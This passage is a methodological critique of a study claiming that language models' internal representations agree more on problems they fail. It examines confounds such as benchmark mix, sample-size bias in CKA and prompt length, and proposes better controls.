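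On a scale where 0.5 is chance, this spread separated the two types with a score of 0.89 in the trained model and 0.52 in the untrained one. Tokenization still affected the trained model's results, so the analysis also records whether words share a final token. This test examines one model at a time, but one could compare two models by correlating their tables of which examples affect which, then use an untrained copy to measure how much of the agreement comes from tokens.

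### A claim about problems that models fail

Usama and Chang's study of reasoning is a useful case for these checks. They compared models on 800 problems, 200 from each of four benchmarks. Average CKA was 0.897 on the 201 problems that at most 4 of 14 models solved, and 0.830 on the 224 that at least 10 solved. They call this a difficulty inversion, because the Platonic Representation Hypothesis seems to predict more agreement where models succeed. The gap was similar, 0.062, when they added two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters.

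A shared tokenizer is not the main cause of the match. Judging by the families listed, at most about 10 of the 91 pairs share one. Those pairs' gaps would have to average about 0.61 to produce the overall average gap of 0.067 on their own. The prompts' final tokens are also an unlikely cause if every prompt ended with the same token, as the embedding-layer score of 0.000 suggests.

The mix of benchmarks is a more serious concern, because problems from the same benchmark share wording and format. If the hard and easy groups contain different mixtures of benchmarks, that alone could make CKA differ between them. Within single benchmarks, the gap was 0.110 for science questions, 0.084 for common misconceptions, 0.007 for commonsense completion and −0.122 for mathematics. The simple average is 0.02, less than a third of the pooled gap.

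Even these separate results may partly reflect sample size, since ordinary CKA is higher in smaller groups. If a benchmark had 40 hard problems and 100 easy ones, pure noise in 100 dimensions would score about 0.71 on the hard group and 0.50 on the easy group. A benchmark with mostly hard problems would show the reverse. Usama and Chang attribute the reversal in mathematics to the small number of correct ways to do arithmetic, but they don't report how many problems from each benchmark were in each group.

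Sample size can't fully explain why similarity is higher on the hard problems. The pooled comparison used 201 and 224 problems, and by the same approximation, sizes that close can produce a difference of at most 0.03. Mutual k-NN, which is much less biased, was also higher on the hard problems (0.645 against 0.584). In four base models, CKA was 0.962 on 173 problems that all of them failed and 0.827 on 100 that all of them solved. The hard group was larger there, so the bias should have raised its score less than the easy group's. (The paper gives this gap as 0.117, but the two scores differ by 0.135.) The difference between hard and easy problems is probably real, but it may come from their wording rather than from how models reason about them.

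The pattern across layers counts against a simple effect of shared words. The gap was absent in early layers, where shared words matter most, and peaked at layer 18 of 20. But the predicted next token shapes the hidden states that late in the network. Usama and Chang tested whether models agree more when they give the same answer and found that they agree less, but they used only layers 5 to 15.

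They propose that hard problems spread a model's attention more widely, which makes models more alike. They measured this spread by entropy, whose maximum rises with the number of tokens in the prompt, so longer problems could show wider attention simply because they are longer.

The transfer result has a similar weakness. A probe trained to predict whether one model would answer correctly was 66% accurate on another model, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Some benchmarks are easier than others, so a probe that only detected which benchmark a problem came from might gain those three points.

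A better test would take equal numbers of hard and easy problems from each benchmark, match them for length and use debiased CKA. Usama and Chang already have the most useful control, untrained models, but report only an overall score for them. Splitting that score by difficulty would show whether the untrained models' representations are also more similar on the hard problems. If they are, the inversion comes at least partly from the problems themselves.
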